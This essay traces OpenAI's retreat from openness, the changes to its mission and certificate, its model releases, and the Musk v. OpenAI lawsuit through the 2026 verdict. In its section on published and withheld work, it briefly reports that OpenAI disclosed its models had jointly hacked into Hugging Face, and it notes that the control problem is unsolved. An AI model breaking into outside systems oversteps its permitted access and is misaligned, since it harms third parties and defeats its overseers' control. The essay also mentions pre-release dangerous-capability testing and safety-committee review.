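OpenAI's application for tax exemption records what the founders told a government agency they would do. It is not a reliable guide to their private intentions, because applicants have an obvious reason to sound generous. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that a charity whose plans change must report this on its annual tax returns, and that OpenAI had done so.

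Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the mission statements in those returns from 2016 to 2024. In the original, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", but it dropped that line in 2018. In 2021 it changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself.

OpenAI also amended the certificate on 23 April 2020. Under the new version, the corporation will "seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit when applicable, and the words "open source" no longer appear. A company can distribute technology by selling access to it, and OpenAI started doing so seven weeks later. The Verge attributes the 2020 wording to the 2015 certificate, which makes the change easy to miss.

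In its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations called the amendment an illegal diversion of charitable assets. It argued that OpenAI had changed its purpose to make money, although it accepted that there was "reason for concern about open source AI". The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it on its own, because OpenAI had already been withholding work on safety grounds for more than a year.

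### What OpenAI published and withheld

At first OpenAI behaved much as Altman had said it would. It published papers and code, and in 2016 it released Gym, a free toolkit for training and comparing learning programs. In April 2018 it published a charter of its principles, in which it said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

This happened ten months later with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable prose by repeatedly predicting the next word. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version, the training code and the data, fearing that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had built a copy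 of the full model for about $50,000 in computing time. The episode was a fair trial of cautious publication, but such a delay only works until others can do the same research.

In 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but never released the weights. It sold access through an API, a service that lets other companies' software send requests to a model running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI said that the income would pay for research, that most people could not afford to run so large a model, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. These are reasonable arguments for an API, but they do not explain why OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model that September. OpenAI said the deal would not affect its other customers, but Microsoft could now build on the model itself while everyone else could only send it requests. In 2015 Altman had promised that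 everyone, not only Google, would be able to use OpenAI's AI.

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report omitted the model's size, design, training data, training method and computing power, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told the journalist James Vincent that competition was the more pressing reason for the moment, though he expected safety to overtake it. He also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." His email to Musk shows that he had expected the change since OpenAI's first weeks, although this remark makes it sound like a lesson learned from experience.

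Competition has also pushed OpenAI towards openness. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model with open weights, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that open source wasn't the company's highest priority. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. The company said it wanted people to be able to run and adapt AI on their own machines, including people in poorer countries who could not pay for the best closed models.

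The licence was permissive, as Altman had described to Levy, but OpenAI did not publish the training data. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched a more capable model, GPT-5, and kept its weights private.

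OpenAI still follows this policy in late 2026. It sells access to its strongest models and keeps their weights and much of their design secret. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), its directors may consider only the mission, not profit, when they decide questions of safety and security. This could stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model to please investors, but it doesn't require OpenAI to publish any model, even if it is safe.

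OpenAI also now has something like the "second key" that Altman proposed in October 2015. Its Safety and Security Committee reviews models before release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has said that its requests for more information have often delayed releases, and that nobody had resisted when it used its powers. *Not for Private Gain* (2026) welcomed this but noted that OpenAI had given few details of when or why the committee had intervened.

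Neither the committee nor the secrecy has solved the control problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models.

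## The founding promises in Musk v. OpenAI

When Musk sued in 2024, he argued that OpenAI's founders had promised him a nonprofit that would share its technology. He called these promises the "Founding Agreement", although no document has that name. OpenAI replied that no such contract had existed and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. Altman told Levy that whatever OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, which seems to support Musk's argument. There is no sign that Musk's lawyers used the interview, however, and it might have hurt his case if they had.

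### The quarrel over a for-profit

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computers they needed. Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2025), write in the *Second Amended Complaint* that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on computing that year. The founders discussed setting up a company that could sell shares but could not agree on who would control it.

In the complaint, Musk describes this as a money-making scheme that Altman and Brockman pressed on him. He quotes his 20 September 2017 email telling them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit". He does not explain what provoked it. Earlier that day, Sutskever had written to him that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever argued that the founders had started OpenAI to prevent an AI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to let one of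 them become a dictator if he chose. In the same email, he asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

The exchange supports OpenAI's claim that Musk would have accepted a for-profit on his own terms, but it doesn't show that he would have accepted one on other people's terms.

Altman replied the next day that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk's lawyers later treated this reply as a term of the alleged contract, claiming that Altman had "made a firm commitment" to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. But the phrase "firm commitment" comes from Musk's email demanding one. Altman had only expressed enthusiasm, and by January 2018 he was proposing to raise money by selling a cryptocurrency. Musk talked him out of it, saying OpenAI would lose its credibility.

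Musk left the board that February, after the others rejected his proposals to take control of OpenAI or merge it into Tesla. On 6 March 2019 Altman emailed him a draft announcement of OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company whose investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their investment. Musk answered, "Please be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm ..." His lawyers say this reply shows "evident displeasure", but he did not object that the new company broke a promise.

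### From the first lawsuit to the trial

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk*, OpenAI called the case "incoherent" and "frivolous" and suspected Musk of using the lawsuit to get hold of its proprietary technology. Musk was by then running a competitor, xAI. He withdrew the suit in June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

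Musk sued again on 5 August, in federal court, and later added Microsoft as a defendant and xAI as a plaintiff. By May 2025 the complaint had 21 counts, including fraud, antitrust violations and racketeering, and his lawyers were calling OpenAI a "market-paralyzing gorgon".

Gonzalez Rogers had already dismissed the claim that the parties had made an express contract, meaning one they had explicitly agreed to, and she did not let Musk rewrite that claim. His lawyers left it in the new complaint only because so many of their other claims referred back to it. They could still argue for an implied contract, which a court infers from how people behaved, and for fraud and unjust enrichment, which is keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else.

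Meanwhile, OpenAI was planning to change its structure again, this time to free its business from the nonprofit's control. In November 2024, Musk asked the court to stop it. The judge called his claim of irreparable harm "a stretch" and refused. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, and OpenAI countersued Musk for trying to slow it down. The California Attorney General declined to join Musk's case.

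OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025. In October it put its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh its stated public mission as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit received 26 per cent and Microsoft 27 per cent. This was less drastic than the conversion Musk had sued to prevent, but OpenAI now had ordinary shareholders, and Altman had told Levy it was better off without them.

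In January 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft made a last attempt to avoid a trial. Gonzalez Rogers said at a hearing that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). A week later she ordered the trial to go ahead, Bloomberg Government reported. Openness, the main subject of the surviving passages of the Levy interview, had become secondary to OpenAI's nonprofit status.

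The trial began in Oakland on 27 April. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Shortly before the trial, he had asked the court to give any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit. This made it harder to accuse him of suing for the money, but did not address OpenAI's complaint that he was trying to cripple a competitor.

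Each side spent much of the three-week trial attacking the other's honesty. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants could not win. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates". That was an exaggeration if she meant to include what he said about openness, because the certificate of incorporation and the Levy interview both partly corroborate him on that subject.

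When Molo asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of his expert witnesses, could discuss, the judge answered that existential risk, the possibility that AI might destroy humanity, was outside the scope of the case. This limit was reasonable, since a jury can decide whether someone broke a promise without deciding whether the promise was wise. But it also excluded the argument Musk and Altman had made to Levy, that the world would be safer with many AIs than with a few.

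### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had filed his claims after the statute of limitations expired. The jury was only advisory, OPB reported, but the judge accepted its finding at once. She dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust as untimely, according to Fortune (2026). A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated assets only for the charitable purpose they were given for.

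The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline. So the court did not decide whether Altman had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit or an open one, whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had breached that trust.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In his view, Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and "the only question is WHEN they did it!" The jury had just answered a question about timing. Musk is right that the verdict did not clear them, but it also did not find that they had stolen anything.

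The judge suggested that Musk would struggle to win an appeal. Appeal courts seldom overturn a finding about what somebody knew and when, though they readily correct mistakes of law. Searches in early December 2026 found no report that Musk had filed a notice of appeal or a brief, or that the Ninth Circuit had ruled. One reason for a delay may be his antitrust claims, which the judge had set aside for a possible second phase, because a party usually cannot appeal until the trial court has dealt with the whole case. Those claims do not look promising, since Swift (2026) reported that the judge had concluded from the trial that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

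### Who has used the interview

Musk's lawyers did not cite the interview where it would have helped them most. In both the 2024 state complaint and the 2025 federal one, they based their account of the founding on emails, the certificate of incorporation and the launch announcement. In the federal complaint they also alleged that Altman and OpenAI kept reaffirming their promises "both publicly and to Musk directly", and gave as examples the certificate, OpenAI's charter, its online announcements and its communications with Musk.

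Web searches for the interview's title alongside the trial's exhibits and testimony found no use of it at the trial either. The list of exhibits compiled by The Verge begins with Altman's email of June 2015. The interview may still have come up. The trial included hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and a lawyer could have read a line of the interview to a witness without any reporter mentioning it.

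Campaigners who wrote to the attorneys general also used Altman's emails and the amended certificate. In their brief, the former employees could use what OpenAI had told its staff.

The interview affected the court case indirectly. Alexander's essay, which quoted it, prompted Sutskever's email about becoming "less open", and that email was some of the best evidence in OpenAI's defence.

Writers have found the interview far more useful than lawyers have. Alexander and Bostrom quoted it to examine the safety argument, and Isaacson used Musk's remarks to explain why Musk had wanted to found OpenAI. Levy returned to the Dr. Evil exchange in his 2023 Wired cover story. These writers wanted to know what the founders believed, or at least said they believed, and didn't need to show that Altman had made a binding promise.

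### What a press interview could prove

Musk's lawyers had reason to prefer the emails to the interview because the emails record what the founders told one another. Some also contain the same ideas as the interview. In a 2016 email quoted in the complaint, Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to ensure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

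The rules of evidence would have made the interview harder to use in court. Musk could have offered Altman's words against him, because American courts generally admit a party's own statements when the other side presents them. But Levy's article only reports those words, so unless Altman confirmed the quotations, Musk might have needed Levy to testify, which journalists often resist.

The main difficulty for a contract claim is that Altman was talking to a reporter. He wasn't offering Musk anything in exchange for Musk's donations, and "it will just be open source" sounds more like a prediction than a promise. At most, the interview could have helped a court interpret vaguer documents. For example, Altman's remarks suggest that he expected "when applicable" in the certificate to mean nearly always.

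However, Altman's promise to Levy was broader than the contract Musk alleged. According to the complaint, the contract allowed OpenAI to withhold technology that was dangerous or raised genuine safety concerns, but Altman made no such exception in the interview. If Musk had relied on the interview, OpenAI could have asked which promise he thought he had been given. His lawyers already had problems with wording. When they listed the contract's terms, they quoted the certificate's line about open source without "when applicable", although they had quoted the full sentence earlier.

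Fraud would have been even harder to prove from the interview. Musk would have had to show that Altman made a promise he didn't intend to keep, and that Musk relied on it. Altman's earlier emails suggest that he was overstating his plans to Levy, but he had sent those emails to Musk, who had agreed to keep some work private. Musk also gave the interview alongside Altman and, by his own account, had committed to funding OpenAI six months earlier. Musk could hardly claim to have been misled in the same way as Levy's readers.

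The interview is most relevant to the charitable trust claim, because the terms on which a charity seeks donations help establish what it may do with them. Musk's lawyers cited a California law that requires people who solicit charitable gifts to use them for the purposes they declared. Altman was describing OpenAI's purpose to the public on the day it announced its donors. A court could give his description weight even though he wasn't making Musk an offer. The interview could also help show that Microsoft knew OpenAI's intended purpose when it invested.

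Even so, a court would probably have given more weight to the certificate, which is the charity's formal statement of its purpose. The passages that other writers have quoted from the interview also do not contain a promise to remain a nonprofit forever. Altman praised OpenAI's freedom from shareholders but did not rule out having them in the future.

### How the interview bears on the deadline

The interview could have helped OpenAI, although the court made no finding about it. The deadline for suing generally starts to run when the injured person knows of the wrong or has good reason to suspect it. Musk's claims had limits of two and three years, according to The Ringer (2026). Counting back from August 2024, he needed to have had no good reason to suspect a breach before August 2022 for the two-year claim and August 2021 for the three-year claim.

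If Musk had persuaded the jury that Altman's words to Levy were a binding promise to share everything with everyone, OpenAI would have broken that promise well before August 2021. Its restrictions on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and its exclusive licence to Microsoft would each have been a breach, and all were public by September 2020. When OpenAI announced the licence, Musk tweeted that it seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

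A vaguer promise would have made the deadline easier to meet. If OpenAI had to open source its technology only "when applicable", Musk could say that he had given it the benefit of the doubt over GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had lost patience only with the secrecy around GPT-4 in 2023. His lawyers argued roughly this, describing GPT-2 and GPT-3 as examples of openness and dating Altman's betrayal to 2023. To sharpen the contrast, they alleged that OpenAI had released no report on GPT-4, although it had released a sparse one. But OpenAI could also more easily claim to have kept a vaguer promise.

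Musk had a better answer to the deadline for suing over the for-profit company, an issue on which the interview matters less. In the complaint, his lawyers conceded that a charity may use a business to raise money and said the issue was "one of degree". On this view, he could have known about OpenAI LP in 2019 without knowing that the business would take over the charity. He told the jury that his suspicions developed in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. In October 2022, he texted Altman that OpenAI's reported $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch".

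The Ringer found the phases too convenient, because many of Musk's old tweets and emails suggested he had felt betrayed years earlier. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI based its defence on showing that any harm had happened before 2021. The jury did not need Levy's interview to accept this, because Musk's own complaints about OpenAI were better evidence of what he knew than anything Altman had said in 2015.
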